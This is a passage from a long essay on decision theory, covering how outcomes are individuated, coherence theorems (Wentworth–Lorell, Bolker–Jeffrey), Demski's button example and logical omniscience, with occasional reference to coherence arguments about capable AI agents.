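2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home after turning down the mountains

Maurice's preferences are now no longer circular, and his explanation is sensible. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but leaves the big apple when choosing between the two apples. The guest's explanation, politeness, is sensible too. But as Broome points out, anyone with circular preferences can divide up the outcomes in this way, with or without a sensible explanation, and transitivity then rules out nothing.

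He offers two remedies. The first, his principle of individuation, counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between any two whose differences give him no reason to prefer either. Under either remedy, Maurice's preferences are coherent if looking cowardly is a good reason to avoid staying at home, and cyclic if it isn't. The traveller has wasted her $150 if she merely prefers each city to the one she is in, but not if she enjoys the ride.

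Broome's rule lets transitivity rule out some preferences again, but it requires a prior judgement about which differences are worth caring about. Many people like decision theory because they can use it to be consistent about whatever they happen to want, without first judging the wants themselves. This is roughly David Hume's view of reason. Broome thinks that if Hume's followers reject such judgements, they must accept that rationality doesn't constrain the choices people actually face.

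James Dreier proposed a test, which is to ask Maurice whether he cares about what he turned down. Maurice's circular preferences are irrational if he simply hadn't noticed the circle, but acceptable if he also prefers staying at home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering, which would explain them. Nobody could ever offer him that choice, so he has to imagine it. Mamou replies that people with equally good explanations can fail the test. His Mauricette has the same circular preferences because being in Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would pass Dreier's test, since she may well prefer skiing to staying at home whatever else was on offer.

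Mamou's own view is that decision theory presupposes a description containing everything relevant to the agent and does not assess whether that description is good. That would require another theory, which nobody has yet worked out. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* also criticizes attempts to save the axioms from counterexamples by redescribing the outcomes.

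Mamou seems right about the division of labour, which leaves a gap in the coherence argument. We can judge Maurice by arguing with him about cowardice. But Broome's rule helps us predict what a capable agent will do only if the agent cares about exactly the differences that it is rational to care about, and the argument from avoidable losses gives us no reason to expect that.

### Simple utility functions

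Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, has suggested a reply that doesn't require judging anyone's reasons. A utility function that gives 1 to exactly the histories in which a creature twitches as it does must, in effect, contain the whole list of twitches, so we learn nothing more from it than from the list. But if the utility function has to be simple, the claim that an agent maximizes one can be wrong, because it then means that a simple goal and a simple picture of the world together explain what the agent does better than a simple set of habits would.

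Demski thinks this is often true of people in unfamiliar situations who have time to think. Someone who has driven the same route to work for years may be following a habit or pursuing a goal, and we can't tell which until a bridge on the route closes. If she then finds another way to work, the goal is the better explanation.

This gives the claim content but no reason to believe it. Demski was unsure whether anyone could rework the usual coherence arguments to support simple utility functions in particular. His critic in the same discussion objected that rules such as "never lie" are simple and common, but become very complicated when written as utility functions. Demski agreed that rules sometimes describe an agent better than goals do, and claimed only that goals are the better description often enough to be worth considering.

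Whether a utility function counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it. If the language has a single word for "twitches exactly like this", the creature's utility function is very short. Someone who objects to that language has to say which languages are allowed, which is similar to saying which outcomes are allowed.

### Value only at the end

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, avoids the triviality objection by assuming from the start that only the final state has value. The agent moves through a series of states, and at each step the current state and the action it chooses determine the next state.

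Suppose a courier can travel overnight between any two of three towns, and her employer pays her according to where she is on Friday. Her rule is to stay wherever she is. If this rule is the best one, Ashby must pay at least as much as Barton, because when she is in Ashby on Thursday she stays there instead of going to Barton. Barton must also pay at least as much as Ashby, because she stays in Barton if she is there on Thursday. The same reasoning applies to the third town. So her rule can be the best one only if all three towns pay the same, and in that case every other rule is just as good.

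The theorem identifies all the policies with this defect. The proof works backwards from Friday. Each earlier state has the value of the best state the agent can reach from it the next day. Suppose that on the same day a policy chooses X over Y from one state and Y over X from another. For the policy to be best, X and Y must have the same value, and so must the final states to which the policy leads from them. We can group the final states that must have equal values, either directly or through a chain of others. If there is only one group, the only values that make the policy best also make every policy best. If there are several groups, we can order them by which ones the policy chooses over which and number them in that order, and the policy is best for those numbers.

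The proof doesn't involve a dealer, so it holds whether or not anyone is around to exploit the agent. Wentworth and Lorell also note that the result extends to nearly optimal agents, because conflicting choices between two final states then show that the states' values are close.

The travelling agent, who always moves on to the next city, fails the test too if only her final city matters. She passes if the final state also includes her money, because a utility function that puts a high value on being broke makes constant travel the best policy. The theorem excludes policies that serve no goal of the permitted kind, but it doesn't test whether the goal is sensible.

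Coherence therefore rules out policies only if value is restricted to the end. If rewards can also come along the way, any policy is best for some set of rewards, as Wentworth and Lorell say. They defend the restriction with a comparison from physics. The right arrangement of electric charges can produce any electric field, but only certain fields are possible in empty space, away from the charges. Similarly, coherence constrains behavior when an agent acts now to influence something in the distant future. An agent that fails the test may still maximize something, but mostly things in the near future.

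The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Wentworth and Lorell write that uncertainty about this "completely destroys the proof". They don't derive any probabilities either. One reader complained that the theorem starts from values over outcomes, while the usual theorems start from preferences and have to derive the values from them. That is a fair objection to how much the theorem proves, but it doesn't challenge the proof itself.

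In the proof, two choices can conflict only if different routes lead to the same state. If the courier keeps a logbook of where she spends each night, and we count the logbook as part of the state, then no two routes end in the same state, her choices never conflict, and every rule she might follow passes the test. The logbook has the same effect as the traveller's sunburn. The theorem constrains the courier's choices only if we leave the logbook out of the description, and it doesn't establish whether she would leave it out herself.

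Yudkowsky replies to Shah that, in practice, the process that produces the agent settles the choice of outcomes. Training that scores results will weed out strategies that waste energy running in circles, as evolution does in animals, so a preference for circular histories wouldn't last. This is plausible where the process does score results. But it is a claim about how agents arise, so it needs evidence about training or evolution that a theorem can't provide.

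Another participant in that discussion imagined a pretend stock market in a class of teenagers who don't care about the pretend money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. The market would offer many easy profits. Someone replied that these pupils would soon run out of money and leave the market to those who traded properly. That may well happen if some of the class care about the money, but if none do, nobody will take the profits.

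### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage distinguished the grand world, which is the complete description, from the small worlds that people work with, which lump many possibilities together. "Dinner at the Italian restaurant" is an outcome in a small world, but it is a gamble in the grand world because the restaurant might be closed.

Lumping possibilities together can distort probabilities, even for an agent who obeys every axiom. Suppose a merchant thinks it equally likely that her country's currency, the crown, will keep its value this month or lose half of it. She cares only about what her money will buy, and twice as much is worth twice as much to her. She can bet on what the currency will do, and the bets pay in crowns. A bet that pays *x* crowns if the currency holds and *y* crowns if it falls is worth

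1/2 × *x* + 1/2 × *y*/2

to her, because after a fall each crown buys half as much. This equals 3/4 × (2/3 × *x* + 1/3 × *y*), and multiplying by 3/4 never changes which bet is better. So if we take sums of crowns as the outcomes, her preferences are exactly those of someone who values crowns equally in all circumstances and gives the currency a 2/3 chance of holding. Savage's method for reading probabilities off bets gives 2/3. If the outcomes are what the crowns will buy, the method gives 1/2.

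As long as she bets in crowns, the mistake does no harm, because the bets rank the same under both descriptions. But suppose she must choose between 30 loaves of bread if the currency holds and 40 if it falls. If the probability that it holds is 2/3, the first offer is worth 20 loaves and the second about 13, while at 1/2 they are worth 15 and 20. An adviser who took her probabilities from her bets in crowns would recommend the wrong offer. A money pump could not have exposed the mistake, since her preferences among bets in crowns are consistent.

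Savage knew of such cases and called a small world of this kind a pseudo-microcosm. He thought people were unlikely to be misled by one, but admitted that he had no practical test for telling it from a sound small world. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, argue more generally that real agents can rarely describe their outcomes as finely as the theory requires, and that when they don't, maximizing expected utility in the small world may lead to a different choice than maximizing it in the grand one.

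Experiments that measure the preferences of language models also take place in a small world, one drawn up by the experimenters. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes described in short texts, then fitted utilities to the answers. The fit was better for larger models. Answers about a fixed list of outcomes could easily have been cyclic, so this result shows that a model's answers about those descriptions are coherent. It doesn't show that the model would divide up the world in the same way without a list, or that it acts on the ranking when given a task. A forced choice also makes a preferential gap hard to tell from indifference. Later tests can reword the options or present the same outcome in more or less detail. If the utilities change, the first set depended partly on how the outcomes were described.

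### Putting what might have been into the outcome

Suppose a hospital has one kidney, and Ann and Bob have equal need of it and an equal right to it. Many people think it better to hold a fair lottery than to give the kidney directly to either of them. If the only outcomes are that Ann gets it and that Bob gets it, expected utility theory can't accommodate this view, because the lottery's utility is an average of the utilities of those outcomes, and an average can't be higher than both. Bradley and Stefánsson group this case with Allais's puzzle. In both, the value of what happens depends partly on what could have happened.

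One solution is to count what could have happened as part of the outcome. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, do so for decisions such as a doctor's choice between a standard treatment and an experimental drug. Their utility function depends on whether the patient survives the treatment she gets, as an ordinary one would, and also on whether she would have survived the other. The doctor can then count it as worse to kill a patient with the drug when she would have lived on the standard treatment than to lose a patient on the standard treatment when the drug would have saved her.

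Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had argued that utilities like this lead to nonsense. In their example, someone has to play Russian roulette with one of two guns. The first has a 1/6 chance of killing him and the second 1/7. He gets one point if he survives the first gun when the second would have killed him, but only half a point if he survives the second when the first would have killed him. If the two results are independent, the first gun has an expected score of 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42, and the second has 1/2 × 6/7 × 1/6, or 3/42. To maximize his expected score, he therefore has to pick the gun that is more likely to kill him. Gelman and Mikhaeil blamed this on a violation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

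Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can support a reasonable choice in another setting. Suppose a judge can release people before trial without bail or demand cash bail, and that 5/6 of those released without bail avoid a new arrest, against 6/7 of those on bail. On the same assumption of independence, bail prevents a new arrest for about 14% of people but causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably release people without bail.

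An agent need not violate the axioms if we define an outcome as the decision together with the results of every option, including those the agent didn't choose. Preferences among lotteries over these larger outcomes satisfy the four axioms exactly when some counterfactual utility function represents them. The proof applies the old theorem to this larger domain. Allais's subjects can also satisfy independence on this domain, because the same sum of money counts as a different outcome when the agent turned down something different to get it.

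With the bigger domain, the agent must also rank policies that no doctor could carry out, such as giving the drug to exactly those patients whom it would save, much as Savage's agent must rank impossible acts. The expected utilities are also hard to estimate, since each patient gets only one treatment and nobody sees what the other would have done. Koch and Imai had already shown that data can determine these expected utilities in every case only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's result. With two options, a utility of that form leads to the same decisions as an ordinary one, but with three or more it may not.

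The old problems also arise again when we look only at what actually happens. Koch and colleagues give an example with three lotteries, each paying one of three amounts with equal probability.

| Lottery | Possible payments |
|---|---|
| *a* | 2, 4 or 9 |
| *b* | 1, 6 or 8 |
| *c* | 3, 5 or 7 |

Suppose an agent wants only to do better than it would have done with the lottery it turned down. If the draws are independent, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, each with probability 5/9. The agent therefore has cyclic preferences when it is offered the lotteries two at a time. The cycle disappears on the larger domain, because "*a* when the alternative was *b*" and "*a* when the alternative was *c*" are different items. This is Maurice's defence, now supported by a theorem. A dealer who charged a small fee for each swap could still lead the agent around the cycle if the agent considered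 each offer separately.

The agent could instead judge every lottery against a fixed list of all the others, whether or not they are on offer. Its choices are then transitive, but its preference between two lotteries can depend on a third that isn't on offer. In one example, the agent prefers *a* to *b* when the unavailable lottery has a 1/4 chance of success, and *b* to *a* when that chance is 3/4. Its ranking of the lotteries can also violate independence.

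Koch and colleagues restate an earlier result about when pairwise choices are guaranteed to be transitive, whatever the lotteries and however their results are correlated. If the order in which the options are listed doesn't matter, transitivity is guaranteed only if the utility is an ordinary utility of the realized outcome plus a term that is the same whichever option the agent chooses. That term can depend on the outcome of the option not chosen, but it never changes a choice.

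## Utility assigned to propositions instead of worlds

So far, redescribing an outcome has meant adding detail to it. The first of the four conditions requires this process to end in outcomes so complete that no further detail could matter to the agent.

Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as one example of an outcome. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely she thinks she is to drown. Each time we look for an outcome whose value to her doesn't depend on her beliefs, we find another gamble. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might be the exception, but no one can describe a complete world, let alone compare two of them.

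The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of expected utility theory that doesn't need complete outcomes, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms in the 1960s.

### The averaging rule

In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the domain consists of propositions, such as "I swim with friends" or "it rains on Sunday". Acts are propositions that the agent can make true. Every proposition has a probability and a utility, and its utility measures how much the agent would welcome learning that it is true.

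*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the central rule with a picnic that will take place in one of three parks. Suppose you give Alder Park a probability of 0.3, Buckeye Park 0.1 and Cedar Park 0.6. Alder has a utility of 8 for you and Buckeye 4. Then you hear that the picnic won't be in Cedar Park, so it must be in Alder or Buckeye. How good is that news? For any propositions A and B that can't both be true, the rule is

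U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

In this example, the utility of "Alder or Buckeye" is (0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.4 = 7. It is closer to 8 than to 4 because Alder is three times as likely as Buckeye. Without the division by 0.4, the utility would be 2.8, which would make "Alder or Buckeye" worse than either park just because both are unlikely.

We can use the same rule to break a proposition into parts. The utility of the swim is the average of the utilities of swimming with cramp and swimming without it, and we can split each of those again. The splitting never has to end, because the rule only requires the utilities at each level to agree with those at the next.

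*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that Jeffrey's number always equals ordinary expected utility if the states are independent of the acts. For the year on the boat, averaging over a seaworthy boat and an unseaworthy one gives 110, as before. If an act is evidence about the state without influencing it, the two numbers can differ. Broome thinks Jeffrey's number then still measures how good the news of the act would be, though it may no longer settle what to do.

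Jeffrey thought the theory's main advantage was that the agent doesn't have to rank impossible gambles, such as a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. The agent combines propositions only with "and", "or" and "not", and each proposition keeps the probability the agent actually gives it.

### The axioms

Bolker's theorem starts from a ranking of propositions. It leaves out the contradiction, which can't be true and so can't be good or bad news. Its assumptions are:

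- Ordering: the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Averaging: if A and B can't both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
- Impartiality: a certain test of whether two propositions are equally probable gives the same answer however one carries it out.
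- Continuity: suppose a series of propositions, each implied by the one before, approaches some limit, and the limit ranks strictly between X and Y. Then from some point on, every proposition in the series also ranks between X and Y. The same holds if each proposition implies the one before.
- Endless refinement: for every proposition in the domain there is a more specific one that could still be true. The domain also contains the "or" of any collection of its propositions, even an infinite one.

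To see how the test in the impartiality axiom works, suppose a fourth park, Elm, would suit you exactly as well as Alder, and both would suit you better than Cedar. If you prefer "Alder or Cedar" to "Elm or Cedar", you must think Alder is more likely than Elm, because it raises the average more. If you are indifferent, you must think they are equally likely. According to the axiom, it doesn't matter which third park we use, as long as you don't like it exactly as much as Alder and Elm.

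Ordering and averaging are the only assumptions here that look like requirements of rationality, and ordering includes the problematic assumption of completeness. The assumption that propositions can be refined endlessly is clearly structural, since a person who runs out of details to add to "I swim with friends" hasn't made a mistake. Continuity is also structural, because it concerns infinite series of propositions that nobody will ever compare.

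Impartiality is harder to justify. It seems reasonable once we think of a proposition's utility as a probability-weighted average, but the axioms are supposed to establish that such weights exist. Broome finds this unsatisfactory, though he adds that one of Savage's axioms has the same defect. Bolker was still concerned about impartiality decades later, and in *The Logic of Decision* (1998), his notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, he listed doing without it as one of two philosophical challenges for his theorem.

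Zoltan Domotor later found axioms for Jeffrey's theory that also cover agents with finitely many propositions. But for these agents, far more combinations of probabilities and utilities fit the same preferences.

### Losing money on sealed envelopes

The argument from avoidable loss supports averaging. Suppose a travel shop sells sealed envelopes, each with a ticket to Lisbon or Oslo. A customer prefers either ticket to an unopened envelope, which violates averaging. She will pay a euro to open hers a week early, although she can't change her plans and will fly to the same city either way.

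Another customer likes a sealed envelope better than either city. Whenever the shop tells her which ticket she has, she pays a euro to exchange it for another sealed envelope, and the shop can repeat this until she runs out of money.

Either customer might reply that she cares about suspense. Going to Lisbon after a week of suspense is then a different proposition from just going to Lisbon, so she hasn't violated anything. This is Maurice's defence again, and because propositions can be refined endlessly, there is always a further difference to appeal to.

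The theory does put one new limit on Maurice. "I stay at home" is a proposition even though it leaves open what he turned down, and its utility is an average over the possibilities. So his ranking of home, Rome and the mountains can't be cyclic at any one moment. But once someone offers him a trip to the mountains, he knows that staying at home means turning that trip down, and the utility of staying at home changes. His choices on three different days can therefore still form a cycle.

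The theory also permits the choices Allais's subjects made, because no axiom requires an agent to value getting nothing equally in his two choice problems. The theory doesn't need independence, and Broome notes that averaging is much weaker. Independence applies to mixtures with any probabilities, whereas averaging applies only to propositions combined with the probabilities they already have. So the representation theorem still holds without complete outcomes, but it rules out even less behaviour than before.

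### One ranking, many probabilities

Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a probability P and a utility U that obey the averaging rule, and the agent prefers A to B exactly when U(A) is greater than U(B). The proof uses the product P(A) × U(A). These products add up over incompatible propositions just as probabilities do, so utility is the ratio of two additive quantities. We can replace these quantities with certain weighted sums of the two without changing the ranking.

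Other numbers P′ and U′ represent the same preferences exactly when there are constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* such that, for every proposition A,

U′(A) = (*a* × U(A) + *b*) / (*c* × U(A) + *d*)

P′(A) = P(A) × (*c* × U(A) + *d*).

The constants must meet three conditions. First, *a* × *d* − *b* × *c* must be positive, or the ranking would reverse or become a tie among all propositions. Second, *c* × U(A) + *d* must be positive for every A, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. Third, it must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the proposition's probability stays at 1. If *c* is 0, the probabilities stay the same and the utilities change only in scale and zero point, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If *c* is not 0, the probabilities change too.

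Abram Demski gives an example in *Probability is real and value is complex*. A traveller has to take the left or right road, and she may be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left road leads to a golden city and the right road to a wasteland full of bandits. In Right World, the left road leads to a swamp and the right road to a pleasant village. At first she considers all four combinations equally likely. The table shows her original numbers and those we get from the formulas with *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = −1/2 and *d* = 1.

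| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left road, golden city | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Right road, bandits | 1/4 | −1 | 3/8 | −2/3 |
| Left road, swamp | 1/4 | −1/2 | 5/16 | −2/5 |
| Right road, village | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 2/3 |

The four places rank in the same order both times. The left road has a utility of 1/4 on the original numbers and 2/7 on the new ones, while the right road has −1/4 and −2/9, so she goes left in both cases. But her beliefs are very different. On the original numbers, the left road is as likely to lead to the city as to the swamp. On the new ones, it leads to the swamp with probability 5/7, but the city's utility is twice as high, which offsets its lower probability.

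A reader objected that the traveller can't have the second set of beliefs if she considers her choice of road independent of which world she is in. That is true, but this independence is part of her beliefs, and we can't infer it from her preferences. With the merchant who bet in crowns, a choice between loaves of bread could show which probabilities were hers. The traveller's preferences among the propositions in the domain can't show this, because both sets of numbers rank every proposition the same way.

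Bolker's theorem determines an agent's probabilities and utilities less precisely than Savage's does. Savage's theorem uses preferences over impossible gambles, while Bolker's uses only the agent's ranking of things that might actually happen, which provides less information.

The exception is when the utilities have no upper or lower limit. Then *c* has to be 0, because any other value would make some probability negative, so the preferences fix the probabilities. Von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage agents can't have such utilities, because someone could build a gamble of infinite value from them. Jeffrey's agent can, because nobody can assign new probabilities to its propositions. But Broome complains that nobody has explained in intuitive terms which preferences are unbounded in this way.

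Another remedy is to start with more than preferences. Joyce (1999) proves a Bolker-style theorem that takes both probability and preference as basic, each under a supposition, so we don't have to infer the agent's beliefs from its preferences.

In this theory, a perfectly coherent agent's preferences are compatible with many different combinations of beliefs and desires. This doesn't matter for predicting which road the traveller takes, but it matters for the coherence argument, which is often supposed to show that a capable agent has definite beliefs and desires.

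### Demski's case against utility functions

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey's theory against a view he calls reductive utility, which has three tenets:

1. The possibilities an agent has beliefs about are, more or less, the physical configurations the universe could have.
2. The agent's preferences come from a utility function that assigns a number to each of these configurations.
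3. A computer could calculate that function.

Demski admits that he may be attacking a straw man, since he hadn't seen anyone defend the whole view in writing, but he thinks many people assume a good part of it. The view also has the strange consequence that if the universe is made of quarks and someone cares about beauty, her utility function has to be able to identify beauty from a complete list of quarks.

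His alternative starts from what the agent can think about. The agent has beliefs about tables as well as quarks, and neither has to be defined in terms of the other. A world would be a proposition specific enough to settle everything, and there may be no such propositions. The agent evaluates a swim directly, without averaging over all the worlds in which it swims. Coherence only requires this value to be consistent with the values of swimming with cramp and swimming without it.

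Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. His readers disagreed about this. One said he considers an action by thinking about what will probably happen and, separately, how good it would be. Another said he only tries to picture what the action would lead to and doesn't then score it.

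In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy agrees that utility shouldn't be a function of physical configurations, because an agent would then need a new utility function every time its theory of physics improved. But she thinks Jeffrey's theory offers at best a hint of a solution. In her view, a full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their utilities, and would include a proof of something useful about such agents.

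She also doesn't think that a solution requires giving up utility functions, since her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them. Her criticism seems fair, because Bolker's theorem applies to any set of propositions that is rich enough, and someone still has to specify which propositions an agent has.

### The button

Demski's argument against the third tenet uses a button that the agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10 regardless of the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write the history of the universe as an endless string with a 1 for the day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day.

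Demski calls a utility function computable if a program can take any history and any margin of error and, after a finite time, print a number within that margin of the correct utility. If such a program existed for the button and received the history of all zeros and a margin of 1, it would have to print a number close to −10 and stop. By then it would have read only finitely many digits, say the first thousand.

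The history in which the agent presses the button on day 1,001 has the same first thousand digits, so the program prints the same number for it. But the correct answer for this history is 10, so no such program exists. The same reasoning applies to any utility function that can jump because of something arbitrarily far in the future.

People who accept the third tenet might be happy to exclude such preferences, since they cause paradoxes. But there is nothing obviously wrong with wanting someone to press a button sooner or later, and according to Demski the agent can track how well things are going without evaluating a whole history.

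In his example, the agent assigns probability 1/4 to pressing the button on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. After *n* days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button is 1/(2^*n* + 1). The agent's expected utility is 20 times this probability, minus 10.

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
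|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

This takes little computation. The utility of a history depends on the entire infinite string, but the expected utility changes only a little each day and approaches −10. An agent that could choose when to press the button would press it at once, since waiting can't be worth more than 10.

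One reader objected that Demski had made the problem hard by choosing a bad description of the world. If only the button matters, there are just two worlds, one where the agent ever presses it and one where it doesn't, and a function on two worlds is easy to compute. Demski replied that an agent can't observe whether it ever presses the button. It can only observe each day whether it has pressed the button that day, and its picture of the world has to include those observations.

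He also considered adding a digit at the front of the string that is 1 if a press ever occurs, so that a program could read off the utility immediately. The difficulty is then telling which strings describe possible histories. A 1 followed by zeros forever does not describe one, but no program could detect this by reading finitely many digits.

### When waiting pays

The example is harder to handle if the agent has a reason to wait. Suppose pressing the button on day *n* is worth 10 − 1/*n*. Each day is then slightly better than the one before, so there is no best day, and the agent cannot follow a rule to choose the best policy.

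An agent might wait every day because it is confident that it will press the button later. Instead of Bolker's axioms, Demski prefers logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims that an agent can't yet prove or refute. He accepts that an agent using logical induction could wait forever while coherently believing that it would eventually press the button. He regards this as a problem to solve, perhaps by giving the agent feedback about its mistakes.

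This case is also a problem for the coherence argument, which is about incoherent agents that lose things they value. This agent ends up with −10, although it could have had at least 9 by pressing the button on any day. Yet its beliefs and values are coherent on each day, and it did not take the loss on any particular day.

### A button controlled by a random program

Kosoy doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions. She is wary of generalizing for its own sake when nobody thoroughly understands the simpler, computable case. She also doubts that Jeffrey's theory handles uncomputable utility functions as easily as Demski suggests, and gives a counterexample.

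Suppose someone writes a random computer program by tossing a fair coin for each binary digit. A machine then runs the program and presses the button on day *n* if the program halts after exactly *n* steps. The agent can work out the probability of any finite series of days by checking what the possible programs do in that many steps. But to calculate the expected utility at the start, it needs the probability that the machine ever presses the button. This is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it.

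The reason is that the constant contains too much information. If we knew its first hundred binary digits, we could find out which programs of up to a hundred digits ever halt. We would run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that halted, until the total reached the number given by those hundred digits. Any program of up to a hundred digits still running at that point would never halt, because halting would push the total above the true value. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs halt.

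By running more programs for longer, the agent gets estimates that rise towards the correct probability, but it can never calculate how far below that probability an estimate still is. So the expected utility fails the same test that Demski applied to the utility function, because no program can compute it to within a given margin of error.

Demski's calculation was easy because he chose convenient probabilities, but his example shows that expected utilities can be computable even when the utility function isn't. Kosoy asks how often this happens, and nobody seems to have answered. Demski says that logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs, even in the long run, about whether programs halt or whether people stop procrastinating.

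He also conceded that he had run three separate points together:

- We can define beliefs directly on propositions, without worlds.
- We can define utilities directly on propositions as well.
- Uncomputable utility functions seem strange if utility belongs to worlds, but more natural if it is a coherent set of expectations about propositions.

Demski wrote that he had set up a false dichotomy by attacking a view that denied all three points. Someone could reject quarks as the basis of utility and still insist that utility be computable. Kosoy's counterexample counts only against the third point. The first two, as Demski says, are mostly what Jeffrey had argued decades earlier.

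### Do the worlds come back?

Doing without worlds seems less radical in light of a theorem Marshall Stone published in 1936. By this theorem, we can redescribe the propositions in any Boolean algebra (a collection of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not") as sets of points.

A point is a list that contains, for every proposition, either that proposition or its negation, chosen so that no finite number of the choices contradict one another. Each list settles every question the propositions can express, much as a world would. We then replace each proposition with the set of all lists that include it. "And" becomes intersection, "or" becomes union, and "not" becomes complement.

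Suppose, for example, that someone tosses a coin forever and each proposition is about only finitely many of the tosses. No proposition is completely specific, because we can always add the result of another toss. But each completed list gives the result of every toss, so the points are the infinite sequences of heads and tails. These sequences are worlds that we have constructed from the propositions.

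If Bolker's axioms hold, a standard result in measure theory also gives us a utility function on the points. The utility of each proposition is the average of this function over the points in the proposition's set. In this sense, Jeffrey's agent still maximizes the expected value of an ordinary utility function.

However, the function does not determine the utility of any particular world. Under Bolker's axioms, each individual world has probability zero, so we can change its utility to anything without affecting any average. This approach starts with the values of propositions, whereas the reductive view starts with the values of worlds and derives everything else from them.

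Without Bolker's continuity axiom, there may be no such function. Suppose a pot starts at 1, doubles each time the coin lands heads, and becomes worthless for good at the first tail. An agent values the game at whatever is in the pot, so after *n* heads in a row the game is worth 2^*n*. This is the average of its two possible values after the next toss, 2^(*n*+1) and 0, so the agent's values obey the averaging rule at every step.

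But a utility function on whole sequences of tosses can't produce these values. The sequences in which the first tail comes on a given toss must have an average utility of 0, because the pot is then empty. Every sequence contains a tail except the all-heads sequence, which has probability 0. So the average utility over all sequences is 0, but the agent values the game at 1.

Continuity excludes this agent because its values jump in the limit. The propositions "a tail has come up by toss *n*" are all worth 0, but as *n* grows they approach a proposition that is certain, which is worth 1. Like the agent that keeps putting off pressing the button, this agent has values that are consistent from one day to the next but depend on a reward that never arrives. We called continuity a structural axiom, but here it determines whether the agent's values correspond to anything that could happen in the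 end.

Stone's theorem doesn't establish the other tenets of reductive utility either. Each point determines only which of the agent's propositions are true, so it need not be a configuration of the universe. Two universes correspond to the same point if they differ only in ways the agent has no propositions about. The theorem also doesn't make the utility function computable. In the button example, the reconstructed function is the one Demski started with, which no program can compute.

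The agent still needs a complete set of propositions before it starts. It has to treat logically equivalent propositions as the same, and to apply the averaging rule it must know which propositions can't be true together.

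## Agents that do not see the logical consequences of their options

Suppose someone can have either $100 or a closed box. The box contains $150 if the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even, and nothing if it is odd. The digit is even, but she has no computer and only a minute to decide. She gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, so the box is worth $75 to her. She therefore takes the $100, which does not seem to be a mistake even though the box contains $150.

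| | Digit even | Digit odd |
|---|---|---|
| Take the box | $150 | nothing |
| Take the money | $100 | $100 |

A state is normally a complete and consistent description of a way the world might be. No consistent description makes this digit odd, so Savage's theory has no state for the right-hand column. The box therefore pays $150 in every state, which makes it the same act as a gift of $150. The theory can't represent her as preferring $150 to $100 and $100 to the box, because it treats the box and the gift as one act, even though she sees them as different. The other theorems treat equivalent options in the same way.

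The box is a variation on one in Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), where the prize depends on a digit of √2. Logical omniscience means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows. Lipman traces the assumption of logical omniscience to the assumption that states are consistent. If knowing a fact means that it holds in every state, then anyone who knows the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference also knows all the theorems, because the theorems hold in every consistent state where the axioms do.

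In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, you have ten seconds to earn £100 by naming the prime factors of 82,717. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple facts you are sure of, so the laws of probability require you to be sure of it too. The textbook adds that expected utility theory doesn't require agents to calculate anything, but that is because an agent who fits the theory is already certain of whatever its evidence entails.

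Savage acknowledged in 1967 that his theory would require a person betting on a remote digit of pi to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He suspected that any attempt to improve the theory in this respect would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

The argument from avoidable loss doesn't clearly show that she is irrational either. She has $50 less than she could have had, but she lost it through ignorance, and a money pump is supposed to work on agents who know what is coming.

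To represent her choice, we have to change the states. Weakening Savage's other assumptions to make his agent more realistic isn't enough. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) requires only two constant acts that the agent isn't indifferent between, as long as utilities apply only to finite gambles. But its agent still needs a set of possible states, and if those are consistent, the box is still a sure $150.

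### More than one way to be illogical

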